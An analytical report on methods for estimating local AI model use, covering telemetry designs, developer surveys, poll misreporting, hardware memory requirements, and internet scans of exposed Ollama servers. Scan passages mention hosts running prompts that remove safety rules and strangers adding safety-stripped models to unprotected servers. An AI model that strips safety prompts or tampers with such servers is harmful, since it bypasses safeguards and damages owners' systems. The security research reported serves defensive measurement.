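The simplest way to count installations is to give each one a permanent random number. OliveTin, a program for running server commands from a web page, used this method. Its *Update Checks & Tracking (legacy)* describes an installation ID that the program sent with every update check, along with its version and operating system. The developers could count the different IDs they received in a month. However, a permanent ID also lets anyone with the records follow one installation over time, which many people who choose local software would dislike.

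OpenClaw, an AI agent that people install on their own computers and can connect to Ollama, has a design that avoids this. Although OpenClaw is not a runtime, any runtime could use the same method. OpenClaw's description of the service sets out these steps:

1. About once a day, the program asks OpenClaw's server whether a newer version exists. The request carries no installation ID.
2. The server's answer includes the current date as a day number.
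3. If the installation has not yet reported for that day, it sends a separate, empty message with the day number and a gap of 1 to 31 days.
4. The server adds one to its tally for that combination of day and gap. It keeps the tallies and no record of the individual message.

The gap makes it possible to count each installation once. It could give the number of days since the installation's previous report, with 31 standing for a first report or any longer absence. To count the installations active in a given week, an analyst would number the days from 1 to 7 and include a report only if its gap is at least as large as its day number. A gap that large means the previous report came before the week began, so this one is the installation's first of the week.

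| Installation | Day of report | Gap | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old laptop | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Old laptop | 3 | 2 | No |
| Old laptop | 6 | 3 | No |
| New desktop | 4 | 31 | Yes |
| New desktop | 5 | 1 | No |

The five reports give the correct total of two installations. If R(d, g) is the number of reports on day d with gap g, the number of installations active in a 30-day period is:

U = the sum of R(d, g) for every d from 1 to 30 and every g from d to 31

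The server needs only the tallies for this calculation, so OpenClaw could publish monthly active installations without being able to track individual installations. The tallies would provide less information than OliveTin had. For example, they would not show what share of the people who installed the program in March were still using it in June.

OpenClaw also tries to exclude automated traffic at the source. It does not send its daily check when it detects a variable called CI, which test systems usually set. According to OpenClaw's documentation, test jobs would otherwise outnumber real operators "by orders of magnitude". This is better than filtering afterwards, but a temporary machine that does not set the variable still looks like a new installation every time.

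The design has other weaknesses. The program does not retry a failed message, and the server cannot check that a report is genuine. The method counts copies of OpenClaw's stored data, so one person with three computers appears as three installations. OpenClaw had not switched the count on when it published the description, because the production service lacked the database connection needed for the tallies. The method shows what a runtime maker could do, but it has not yet produced a figure.

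### Machines that no count includes

Every method that relies on software contacting its maker misses machines that have no internet connection or sit behind a company firewall that blocks unknown addresses. vLLM, for example, keeps running if it cannot send a report.

Users can also opt out. Setting the DO_NOT_TRACK variable excludes them from both vLLM's reports and OpenClaw's installation count. OpenClaw still checks for updates, but a different setting stops that too.

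Forks, which are separately maintained versions of a program's code, can remove whole groups of users from a project's count. For example, nm-vllm, a fork of vLLM, forces usage reporting off for everyone who runs it. A developer can also send the reports to a different server, so the original project does not receive them.

These gaps are unlikely to be random. Many people run models locally for privacy, and they are probably more likely than other computer users to turn off or block reporting. Ollama promotes local use to government, healthcare and finance, where offices often restrict outside connections. A count may therefore miss the largest share of machines where people have the strongest reasons to run models locally. The software's maker cannot correct for this from its own data because it does not know how many machines do not report.

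In the invented example of the office with 500 offline computers, update checks and telemetry would count none of those computers. They would also count none of the test system's 500 temporary machines if the machines identified themselves as tests, but all 500 if they did not. A runtime maker could therefore report either zero or 500, and neither figure would include any of the 300 people who use the model at work.

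## What surveys, forum activity and hardware figures add

A survey could reach the 300 people in the invented office because it relies on their answers rather than on data their computers send. It could also distinguish local from cloud use and show what people do with their models. But few organisations that survey people about AI ask where the model runs, and most of those that come close survey only software developers.

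### Ollama in the Stack Overflow survey

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), the yearly survey run by a question-and-answer site for programmers, contains the most specific question about a local runtime. Stack Overflow asked respondents who said they use or build AI agents which of a list of tools they had used in the past year for AI agent orchestration or as an agent framework. Ollama, the local runtime, came first with 51.1%, compared with 32.9% for LangChain, a library for building AI applications.

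The 51.1% who reported using Ollama amount to roughly 1,920 people, because only 3,758 people in a sample of about 49,000 answered the question. The published list of answers has no "none of these", and people who had used none of the tools probably skipped the question. About 9,850 people had said in reply to an earlier question that they use agents at work, so the 51.1% can't be taken as Ollama's share among agent users, or among developers as a whole.

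| Group | People | Ollama users as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question about tools | 3,758 | 51.1% |
| Said they use agents at work | about 9,850 | 19.5% |
| Whole sample | about 49,000 | 3.9% |

The 3.9% is best read as a minimum, because people who use Ollama only to chat with a model, and don't use agents, would not have seen the question. But "in the past year" also includes people who tried Ollama once and deleted it.

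Another question in the same survey gives an upper limit. Stack Overflow listed technologies that had recently become topics on its site and asked which ones people had used regularly in the past year and which they wanted to use in the next. Of the 21,329 who answered, 15.4% wanted to use Ollama. Among its regular users, 59.9% wanted to continue. Those who wanted to continue are part of the 15.4%, so if u is the share who used Ollama regularly:

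0.599 × u ≤ 15.4%, and therefore u ≤ 25.7%

At most about a quarter of these respondents were regular Ollama users, and the share would be that high only if nobody new wanted to try it. The true share is probably well below a quarter, since Ollama was attracting a lot of interest at the time.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) has 30,903 responses from 169 countries. The highlights in *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) cover the big model providers and coding agents. Anthropic and OpenAI are almost level, and Claude Code is the most popular agent. These highlights do not help to estimate local use.

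The 51.1% also may not apply to today's agent users. According to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), the share of respondents using agents at work every day rose from 14% in the 2025 survey to 37% in a smaller "pulse" survey in April 2026. Many of the new users probably started with a product like Claude Code, which normally sends requests to a hosted model, and have never needed a local runtime.

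### "Local" agents and "open" models

Some survey results that mention "local" tools don't measure local inference. *AI Coding Agents* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by JetBrains, a company that makes programming software. It reports that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, whether "local agents or remote cloud agents". A local agent here is a program that runs on the developer's computer and edits files there, but the model it uses can run either on that computer or on a remote server.

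In April, JetBrains (2026) described its Junie CLI agent as "local-first" and, in the same paragraph, said users can connect it to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Grok. A developer who uses Junie with an Anthropic model could honestly tell a pollster that they run AI locally, even though Anthropic's servers process every request.

Survey figures on the use of "open" models are similarly hard to interpret. *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports on a survey that SlashData, a developer research firm, ran with Mozilla in May 2026. Among 1,494 developers adding AI features to their applications, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Many of the 79% may use those models through a hosting company. Common complaints about open models included deployment, scaling and infrastructure costs, which suggests that a good number of developers do run the models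 themselves, but probably on servers rather than laptops.

These results also depend on which developers answer. In a survey presented at AI Engineer (2026), a conference for people who build AI products, 94% of respondents used closed models in production. That is far more than SlashData's 71%, even though SlashData did not limit its figure to production.

DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, asked more directly, "Where do you run AI / LLM workloads?" People could choose several answers. In the 2025–2026 results, 47% used managed cloud services, 33% ran their own set-up in the cloud and 30% ran models on-premise, meaning on equipment at their own organisation. The survey also asked how people get graphics processors; 24% said they had their own, and 14% used only ordinary processors.

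The 30% is the closest figure these surveys have for local inference, but it does not measure the share of people who run models on personal computers. One on-premise server may handle requests from a whole company, and the engineer who maintains it may be the only person there who would select that answer. The respondents also chose to join a community about data and machine learning, so the share among all developers is probably lower.

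A survey of web developers has a section on local AI. In *Developer Experience Insights from the State of AI Survey*, dfberry, a developer at Microsoft, welcomes that section but complains that the survey does not clearly distinguish between the company that made a model, the company that supplies it and the place where it runs. For example, Alibaba makes Qwen models, but a user can get one through Hugging Face or Ollama and run it on a laptop or a rented server. A survey would need a separate question about each.

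### Who answers

People who run local models may be much more likely than others to answer a survey about AI. Suppose 5% of developers run local models and are three times as likely as other developers to respond. The survey would then get 15 responses from developers who run local models for every 95 from those who don't, so the estimate would be 13.6% instead of 5%. Collecting more responses would not help, because they would have the same bias.

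Stack Overflow's survey is open to this problem. Respondents choose to take part, and Stack Overflow finds them mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open for human developers only* (2026) encouraged people to share the survey "far and wide". If someone posts the link on a forum for local models, reported Ollama use could jump even if actual use among developers as a whole stays the same. The State of Web Dev AI survey, with 7,258 responses, has the same weakness. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* includes a warning that developers who already care about AI are more likely to fill it out.

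Surveys can also underrepresent some countries. Stack Overflow acknowledges that internet providers' restrictions may make its survey difficult for some people in China to take. In 2025, 12.5% of those who answered its question about models wanted to use Meta's Llama in the following year, and only 4.3% wanted to use Alibaba's Qwen. About eight months later, most new derivatives on Hugging Face were based on Qwen. Some of that gap reflects Qwen's growth in the meantime, but a survey that reaches too few Chinese developers will also tend to understate interest in Chinese models.

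JetBrains does more to correct its sample. It sets quotas for each region, offers the questionnaire in eight languages, and weights the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with JetBrains products. This makes it the better template for a survey of local use. But weighting only corrects differences that the pollster can measure. If enthusiasts for local models are overrepresented among the German Python programmers who respond, giving that group the right weight doesn't remove the bias.

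Comparisons between years also need care because the wording of questions can change. Until 2025, Stack Overflow asked, "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" In 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents "in your role at work". Someone who runs a model at home for a hobby project could reasonably answer yes to the old question and no to the new one.

### Polls of the general public

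Population polls don't focus on developers, but the available ones ask about AI in general. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports on a survey of US adults conducted with the polling firm Blue Rose Research. About 35% of registered voters had used ChatGPT in the past week, and 24% had used Gemini. Epoch AI gives no figure for how many people run a model on their own computer, and readers can't derive one from its results.

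The poll still helps show how precise people's answers are likely to be. In November 2025, 38.9% said they used AI tools "once or twice a week" or more, yet 59.8% of men and 54.4% of women said they had used at least one AI tool in the past week. The questions differ slightly, and some people who rarely use AI may happen to have used it that week. But a gap of more than 15 percentage points suggests that wording matters a great deal, perhaps because naming particular products helps people remember using them. If around 1% of the population uses local models, even a much smaller wording effect would make a survey estimate of that share unreliable.

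Epoch AI also asked people who had used AI in the past week whether their job gave them access to a chatbot, and about 18% weren't sure. People would find it harder to say whether a chatbot runs on their own machine, and few have reason to find out.

### When rare behaviour is misreported

In a hypothetical poll of 10,000 people, 100 run local models and all say so. Of the other 9,900, 1% wrongly say they do, because they misunderstand the question, click the wrong box, or assume that an app installed on their laptop runs the model there. That adds 99 false answers to the 100 true ones. The poll's estimate is 1.99%, about twice the real figure, and about half of the people who said yes were wrong.

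In general, let p be the true share of local users, s the share of local users who say yes, and f the share of everyone else who say yes. The poll then reports:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

An analyst who knew s and f could recover the true share:

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

Nobody knows f for this question, and small changes in f change the estimate a lot. The table assumes that every real user answers correctly and that the poll result is 2%.

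| Non-users who wrongly say yes | True share of local users |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 0% |

A larger poll reduces random error but not the error from false answers. With 1,000 respondents, chance alone can easily move a result of 2% by 0.9 percentage points in either direction. With 100,000, that falls to about 0.09 points, which makes the result look more trustworthy than it is. False answers also distort the follow-up questions. If half of the supposed local users are really thinking of ChatGPT, half of what they report about their favourite model and its uses will describe ChatGPT.

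The same error matters less in surveys of developers. If 20% of a group run local models and 1% of the rest wrongly say they do, the survey result is 20.8%, and only one in 26 yes answers is false. Who responds is a bigger worry than false answers in developer surveys, but the reverse is true in polls of the public, where few people say yes.

It would help to ask follow-up questions about which program people use, which model, and whether it still works with the internet switched off. Someone who names ChatGPT as the program has probably misunderstood the original question. The filter would have to be fairly lenient, because someone who runs a model through an app a colleague set up may not know the model's name. A filter that excludes such people would lower s as well as f.

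Polls can also miss people who use local models without realizing it. Firefox, for example, translates web pages with small models that run on the user's computer. Someone who clicks "translate" is doing local inference but would probably tell a pollster that they don't run AI models locally. If 1,000 such people replaced 1,000 non-users in the imagined poll and all said no, it would have 100 correct yeses, 89 false yeses and 1,000 false noes. Its estimate would be 1.9%, although 11% of the sample use a local model in some form.

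Whether to estimate the 1% or the 11% depends on the purpose. A researcher measuring how much computation has moved off providers' servers should include the Firefox users, but one counting people who choose their own models, and could choose one without safety training, should leave them out. If a survey asks only about "local AI", each respondent has to decide whether using Firefox counts.

### Forum posts and GitHub stars

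r/LocalLLaMA, a forum on Reddit for people who run models themselves, is the best-known gathering place for enthusiasts. Its activity is easy to count, but each count has an obvious flaw as a measure of use. Membership includes people who joined years ago and lost interest. Visitors include people who are curious, or who sell hardware, or who work for hosted providers. Posts come from a talkative minority, and a program that works without trouble gives its users little reason to post.

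*What 265 Reddit Posts Reveal About the Local LLM Community* (Verum Research, 2026) tallies the programs mentioned in posts from May 2026. llama.cpp had 26 mentions, vLLM 21, Ollama 18 and LM Studio 17. Verum Research concludes that llama.cpp is the community's default and that tools which don't work with it are "invisible".

With only 26 mentions, the difference of eight between llama.cpp and Ollama could easily be chance. The ranking is also a poor guide to how many people use each program. vLLM, a server runtime, ranks above both programs that a beginner would be likely to install, and a post about llama.cpp may come from someone who runs it inside Ollama or LM Studio.

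The posts are much better evidence of what enthusiasts are trying to do and what stops them, which download counts can't show. Verum Research found that people want models with about 27 billion parameters, which they consider good enough for serious work, but that these models are hard to run on cards with 12 or 16 gigabytes of memory. Others complain that coding tasks with many steps take 10 to 15 times as long on their own hardware as with hosted tools.

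GitHub, where most of these runtimes publish their code, lets users star projects. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes stars among its measures of open-source AI software. People can star a project with one click, as a bookmark or a compliment, without installing it. Someone who installs LM Studio from its website may not have a GitHub account. Stars also accumulate over the years, so a project's total can keep rising while people stop using it.

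No published study seems to have checked forum activity or stars against the number of people running local models. TechnologyChecker's *Open-Source AI Adoption 2026* (2026) makes a related comparison of 5.6 million open-source AI projects with the small number it could detect in real deployments. But a scan for deployed software can't find a runtime on a private laptop, so a low result does not mean low local use. Attention can also differ greatly from use, as with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has few Hugging Face "likes" for its enormous number of downloads.

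### How much memory a model needs

Hardware figures take a different approach. They leave aside what people do and ask how many machines could run a given model at all. The main constraint is memory, because a model runs at a comfortable speed only if its parameters fit into fast memory. The requirement in gigabytes is approximately:

memory = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + working memory

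Developers usually publish models at 16 bits per parameter, and repackaged copies often reduce this to about 4. At 4 bits, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 8 × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 gigabytes for its parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs 35 gigabytes. Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes.

Working memory mainly holds data the model has computed from the conversation so far. For each token, every layer stores two sets of numbers that the model uses to produce later tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each set contains 8 × 128 numbers of two bytes each, so a token takes up 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes. The 70B version has 80 layers and needs 327,680 bytes per token. The table shows the total for a conversation of 8,000 tokens, or several thousand words, and for one of 128,000, about the length of a long novel.

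| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters at 4 bits | 4.0 GB | 35.0 GB |
| Working memory, 8,000 tokens | 1.0 GB | 2.6 GB |
| Total, 8,000 tokens | 5.0 GB | 37.6 GB |
| Working memory, 128,000 tokens | 16.8 GB | 41.9 GB |
| Total, 128,000 tokens | 20.8 GB | 76.9 GB |

Real files are somewhat larger, because common 4-bit formats keep parts of the model at higher precision and average nearly 5 bits per parameter. The runtime and the screen also need some memory. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore fits on an 8-gigabyte graphics card if conversations stay short. A 70-billion-parameter model needs two large cards, or a computer whose processor and graphics chip share around 64 gigabytes of memory, such as one of Apple's more expensive machines.

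The formula also explains the complaints on r/LocalLLaMA. A 27-billion-parameter model takes 13.5 gigabytes at exactly 4 bits per parameter, which leaves little room for the conversation on a 16-gigabyte card. At 5 bits, the model takes 16.9 gigabytes and doesn't fit.

### From capable machines to users

Each month, Valve invites some users of its game store, Steam, to share their computers' specifications. The resulting Steam Hardware Survey reports the share of those machines with each amount of graphics memory. An analyst would add up the shares for 8 gigabytes and above to estimate how many could run the 8-billion-parameter model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the result would be close to zero, since even the best gaming cards generally have no more than 32 gigabytes.

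The survey covers people who play computer games, who tend to have better graphics cards than most computer users. It leaves out servers and most office laptops. It is also a poor guide to Apple's recent machines, which have no separate graphics memory.

Shipment figures cover more types of buyer, but they count sales, not machines in use. If manufacturers shipped ten million suitable graphics cards a year, about 50 million would be in use if each lasted five years, or 30 million if owners replaced them after three. Some cards sit in shops, and some go to businesses that put eight in one server. Manufacturers also sell certain cards under the same name with either 8 or 16 gigabytes of memory, so a total for all cards, or even for one model of card, may not show how many can run a particular AI model.

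A model too big for the graphics card can still run, more slowly, if the runtime keeps part of it in the computer's ordinary memory. For each token, the computer has to read all of a typical model's parameters once. With ordinary memory that delivers 80 gigabytes a second, it could read the 35 gigabytes of the 70-billion-parameter model about 2.3 times a second, so the user would get roughly two tokens a second, slower than most people read. The 8-billion-parameter model would produce about 20, which is fast enough to use without a graphics card. A count of suitable cards would miss the 14% of DataTalks.Club's respondents who use only ordinary processors.

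Hardware barely limits how many people can run small models. At 4 bits, the median download in Longpre and colleagues' data needs about 0.2 gigabytes and would run on almost any computer sold in the past decade.

Even a clear ceiling is little help in estimating use. In a hypothetical population of 100 million gaming computers, 70 million could run an 8-billion-parameter model. There would be 140,000 users if 0.2% of the owners of those 70 million computers ran one, and 14 million if 20% did. People buy powerful graphics cards to play games and edit video, and many who own one still prefer a hosted model because it is better or faster. JetBrains found that 39% of professional developers use Claude Code at work, and many of them presumably do so on machines that could run a decent model locally.

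Hardware figures are more useful for showing which models few people could run locally. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs about 336 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, and more than 130 even when compressed to an extreme 1.6 bits. Hardly any of the machines in the Steam survey could hold it, so most of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues recorded for it must have gone to servers, to automated systems, or to people who never got the model to run well.

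## Whether exposed servers resemble private ones

Unlike surveys and hardware figures, internet scans can show which models are on working machines. But a scan only reaches exposed servers, and their owners may not be typical.

By default, Ollama accepts connections only at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself, so other machines can't connect. Setting OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0 makes the models available on every network the machine belongs to. According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), a report from a service that searches the internet for unprotected systems, people do this to use the model from a second machine. Ollama does not require a password, so a scanner that finds the server can request its version, its list of models and the details of each one.

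SentinelLABS describes Ollama's default as local only, and so does Ollama's own FAQ, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*. Most exposed servers are therefore probably machines on which somebody changed the default setup. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a security company's warning about a flaw in Ollama, states instead that the program listens on all networks by default. If that were true, exposed servers would be fairly typical of Ollama machines.

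### The SentinelLABS and Censys scan

SentinelLABS and Censys published the most detailed study of these servers in January 2026. Over 293 days in 2025, their scans found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries and recorded 7.23 million sightings of them.

The sightings were very unevenly distributed across hosts. About 36% of them, or 63,000 hosts, appeared only once. Another 13%, or about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times each, averaging about 240, and accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings.

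Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2. The order was the same whether SentinelLABS counted hosts, observations or the days each host appeared. Llama and Qwen2 were both present on 40,694 hosts. The average number of models per observation rose from three in March to four by the last months of the year.

| Feature | Share |
|---|---|
| Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit compression format | 48% of hosts |
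| All 4-bit formats | 72% of observed formats |
| 16-bit formats | 19% of observed formats |
| Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters | 26% of hosts |
| Two or three models installed | 41% of hosts |
| 20 or more models installed | 1.46% of hosts |
| Support for tools | 48% of hosts |
| Support for images | 22% of hosts |
| Models trained to reason step by step | 26% of hosts |

Models with 1 to 3 billion and 4 to 7 billion parameters were nearly as common as those with 8 to 14 billion.

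Tool support means a model can call other software, for example to run code or search files. In Ollama, the program that sends a prompt also supplies the tools, so a model that supports tools carries the same label on a laptop where nobody has ever connected one. SentinelLABS therefore goes too far when it takes tool support as a sign that many of these systems are connected to outside software. The 48% shows how common models with tool support are, not how many servers can act on other systems.

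The study classified the hosts' networks in two ways. By type of network operator, 56% of hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. By broader tier, 32% were on telecom or residential networks and 32% were on those of the largest cloud companies. Between 16% and 19% had no classification, depending on the method. SentinelLABS considers both classifications accurate, but they leave much doubt about how many of these servers are in people's homes.

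Servers rented from small cloud companies tended to stay online and have a model running. Hosts on telecom and residential networks held more models on average but were less likely to be running one at the time of the scan, as one would expect of personal computers. SentinelLABS also reports at least 201 hosts with prompts that remove safety rules, and argues that existing forms of governance don't suit machines like these.

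### Counts from 1,100 to 300,000

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from just over 1,100, in Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers*, to about 300,000, from Cyera. The Cisco count used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

| Source | Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 2025 | 1,100 | Shodan results |
| SentinelLABS | 2025 | 175,108 | All hosts seen over 293 days |
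| Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) | September 2025 | 21,100 | One day, all hosts |
| Censys | September 2025 | 10,600 | The same day, without likely decoys |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 | Servers open without a password |
| Cyera | May 2026 | 300,000 | Not explained |

Much of the difference comes from how long each count lasted. SentinelLABS recorded 7.23 million observations in 293 days, or about 24,700 a day. The same host can appear more than once in a day, so SentinelLABS found at most about 24,700 hosts on an average day. That is close to the 21,100 that Censys found on a single day, so the two counts are compatible.

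Other researchers have found a similar gap. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues that counted 152,137 Ollama addresses over 362 days, and reports that Shodan listed nearly 20,000 exposed servers when checked.

The number of hosts counted over a long period rises partly because new servers replace old ones and partly because addresses change. Scans generally identify a host by its IP address. If an internet provider gives a home server a new address every week, that server can appear as 42 hosts over 293 days, while a rented server with a fixed address appears as one. This would exaggerate both the total and the residential share. It fits SentinelLABS's remark that the host counts look residential while the always-on machines behave more like cloud services.

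Cyera's 300,000 is harder to explain. The company gives no method, and the figure appears in a warning about a vulnerability, where a large number makes the problem look more urgent. Growth can't account for it. Censys found that exposed AI infrastructure of all kinds grew by 63% in nine months, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*. At that rate, the 21,100 hosts of September 2025 would have grown to about 34,000 nine months later. Cyera's figure may be a total collected over a long period, or an unchecked count from a search engine. Until Cyera explains the figure, researchers shouldn't use it as the number of servers exposed at one time.

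Raw search-engine counts can be very misleading. In *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2026) sent requests to 155,423 Ollama listings taken in April 2025 from FOFA, a Chinese search engine similar to Shodan. Only 22,831, or 14.7%, responded, and 7,001 returned a list of models. Some of the others may have gone offline since FOFA recorded them. Many of the listings were also unusual because they did not use Ollama's standard port, the numbered channel on which the program normally accepts connections. Only about 32,000 did, whereas Censys found most of its filtered servers there.

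Hou and colleagues also found that many replies were boilerplate with no real information. Their 2025 preprint, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, reported that 309 of 384 sampled servers (80%) responded. The published version replaces the 80% figure. It reports the same 309 responses but from a sample of 877, and removing the boilerplate leaves 134 responses (15%). It does not explain the change in sample size.

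### Decoys and uninvited guests

Some exposed servers are decoys, often called honeypots, that security researchers set up to attract attackers and record what they do. More than half of Censys's 21,100 hosts were in one of Amazon's networks, and over 70% of those Amazon hosts offered 49 or more different services. No host at Hetzner, the next largest network, offered more than 26. A machine that appears to run dozens of unrelated services is probably a decoy, so Censys excluded every host with more than 45, which cut the total in half.

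SentinelLABS describes no such filter, although Censys was its partner. Its counts of hosts, networks and models may therefore include thousands of decoys.

Even Censys's filter would miss a decoy that imitates only Ollama. Elzer and colleagues built one and ran four copies for 84 days. It contains no model but returns an invented list of models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen. It waits a realistic time before answering, and the more advanced version can repeat a phrase or do simple arithmetic when asked. A scanner reading the list would record a large Llama model on a machine that couldn't run one.

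Sending a prompt is a better test. Censys sent two questions to the models on its 10,600 remaining hosts, and about 1,500 hosts answered at least one. Some of the others may have been real but too slow to answer in time.

The model list on a genuine server can also differ from what its owner installed, because a stranger who can read the list can usually change it. Cornelißen reports that a scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November 2026 found 7,675 open Ollama servers. The lists on 4,209 of them (54.8%) showed signs of outside access. For example, 1,817 servers held models loaded from a bare IP address instead of a normal catalogue. Elzer and colleagues saw visitors try to create, delete and download models on their decoys, including safety-stripped ones. An unusual model on an exposed server may therefore have been added by a stranger.

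Tampering probably affects the data on unusual models more than the data on common ones. A visitor who adds a strange entry to a server's model list raises its number of models, but Llama and Qwen remain on the list. The Rapid7 scan also ran almost a year after the SentinelLABS study ended, and tampering may have been rarer in 2025.

### Which machines a scan can reach

Changing Ollama's OLLAMA_HOST setting does not always expose a machine to the internet. Suppose the translator from the earlier example sets it to 0.0.0.0 so she can use her laptop's model from her phone. Her home router normally blocks connections that start from outside, so scanners cannot find the laptop unless she configures the router to allow those connections. If she makes the same change on a rented server with a public address and no firewall, anyone can reach the server. Scans therefore find rented servers much more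 easily than home computers.

LeakIX says the servers it found "aren't hobbyist setups on home networks". Its figures only partly support this. The four cloud and hosting companies it names account for 4,097 of the 12,269 servers, about a third. Many of the others may belong to smaller hosting companies, but some are probably in homes.

An invented example shows how strongly this selection can distort a result.

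| | Home laptops | Rented servers | All machines | Machines a scan finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,010,000 | 6,000 |
| Share exposed | 0.1% | 50% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Share used only by the owner | 95% | 10% | 94% | 24% |
| Share with a Q4_K_M model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Selection bias distorts an estimate only when the thing being measured differs between exposed and unexposed machines. The scan finds 1,000 laptops and 5,000 servers, which gives a completely wrong idea of how many machines serve only their owner. But it still gives an accurate estimate of the compression format's share, because the format is equally common on laptops and servers.

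Researchers can partly test whether exposed servers resemble private ones by comparing types of network. If a finding is the same on home connections, university networks and large clouds, it is more likely to be true of machines that no scan can reach. The test isn't conclusive, because people who open a home server to the internet may differ from those who don't, but it is the best check available from scan data alone.

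Even perfect data on Ollama would not cover other runtimes. LM Studio users, for example, choose models from a different catalogue. Hou and colleagues' search also found 6,077 listings for vLLM and 4,234 for llama.cpp, but those counts mostly reflect which programs people put on servers and how easily a search engine recognises them.

### Llama on servers, Qwen on the hub

One way to test the scan's results is to compare them with downloads over the same months. The two sources differ on which model family led. SentinelLABS put Llama first for 2025 as a whole, but Qwen was far ahead by December in Lambert and Brand's download figures.

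Downloads and scans disagree partly because downloads count requests for a model during a period, while a scan counts the models still on a disk. Suppose 100 servers download Llama in 2024 and 60 of them add Qwen in 2025. All of the 2025 downloads are of Qwen, but a scan that December finds Llama on 100 servers and Qwen on 60. The rise from three to four models per observation suggests that owners add new models without deleting old ones.

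The ranking also depends on how the scan labels models. "Llama" covers several generations, but "Qwen2" probably leaves out Qwen3, which Alibaba released in April 2025. A single Qwen category might have ranked higher. The scan also probably counts DeepSeek's smaller R1 models as Qwen or Llama, because DeepSeek built them from those models. When Censys queried servers about their prompts, the most common group of responses, at 9%, began by identifying the model as DeepSeek-R1, yet DeepSeek is not among SentinelLABS's top three families.

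Finally, errors in both sources could skew the comparison. Automated traffic inflates hub download counts, and decoy servers that include a Llama model in their fake model lists inflate Llama's share of servers.

The mismatch makes the ranking poor evidence of what people with private machines were choosing by the end of 2025. It doesn't show that owners of exposed servers have unusual tastes, because it has many possible explanations. Together, the two sources support only the conclusion that Llama and Qwen were both very common.

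### What probably holds for private machines

The compression result is the most likely to carry over to private machines. SentinelLABS found that Q4_K_M was the most common format on academic networks, large clouds, small hosting companies and home connections. In an example that Hou and colleagues print from one exposed server, the model listed as "llama3.1:8b" is a Q4_K_M file, so someone who pulls that name onto a private laptop would normally get the same file without choosing a format.

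This reasoning applies mainly to Ollama. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), a study of software for running models on consumer machines, provides a little evidence that Q4_K_M is standard elsewhere. It used that format for all four of its test models, which came from the lmstudio-community account. But the researchers chose the format, so this doesn't show what LM Studio's users pick. The exact 48% shouldn't be applied to private machines, though it seems safe to say that 4-bit formats are much more common on them than 16-bit ones.

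The model sizes found on exposed servers probably also apply to private ones, though less precisely. In Censys's data, 40% of running models took up 2 to 5 gigabytes and 87% took up less than 10. Memory limits model size on ordinary computers in similar ways whether or not they are exposed. Small models also account for most Hub downloads, which is consistent with this pattern.

A scan of exposed servers can show what a typical model looks like, but not how many private users run a much larger or smaller one. Rented servers include machines with far more memory than any laptop, and Censys found a few models that took up more than 500 gigabytes. Private machines include old laptops that can run only the smallest models.

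The total number of private machines cannot be estimated from these counts, because nobody knows what share of machines are exposed. Censys's 10,600 servers would imply about one million machines if one in 100 were exposed, and more than ten million if one in 1,000 were. Changes in the counts over time are only slightly more useful, because the number of exposed servers would fall if Ollama added a password, even if more people were using it.

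Exposed servers are least informative about what people use private ones for. A server's list of models shows that it could translate contracts or write code, but not whether anyone uses it to do so. Censys asked the models on exposed servers, "What is your purpose?" One reply quoted the Gospel of John, which suggests a religious chatbot, and several described services related to mental health. Someone would deliberately put services like these online for other people, so they reveal little about how a laptop's only user runs a model. Models' descriptions of themselves are also unreliable. One reply identified the model as ChatGPT, based on GPT-4, which nobody could download.

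## How many machines and users the counts imply

No proxy gives a total on its own, so any estimate of local use has to combine an actual count with at least one guessed value. Each additional guess widens the range of the estimate, and a calculation that starts from downloads needs three guesses.

### From downloads to machines

The conversion is a simple product:

machines in use = downloads × share made by people × machines per download × share still in use

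The share of downloads made by people corrects for automated traffic. The number of machines per download is above 1 if offices copy files to many computers, and below 1 if people usually try several models on the same laptop. The share of machines still running the model corrects for owners who have deleted it or stopped using it.

The downloads that Lambert and Brand track rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026, an increase of about 1.7 billion. The table combines that increase with assumed low and high values for every other input.

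| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads in a year | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Share made by people (assumed) | 1% | 20% |
| Machines per download (assumed) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Share still in use (assumed) | 10% | 50% |
| Machines in use | 340,000 | 340 million |

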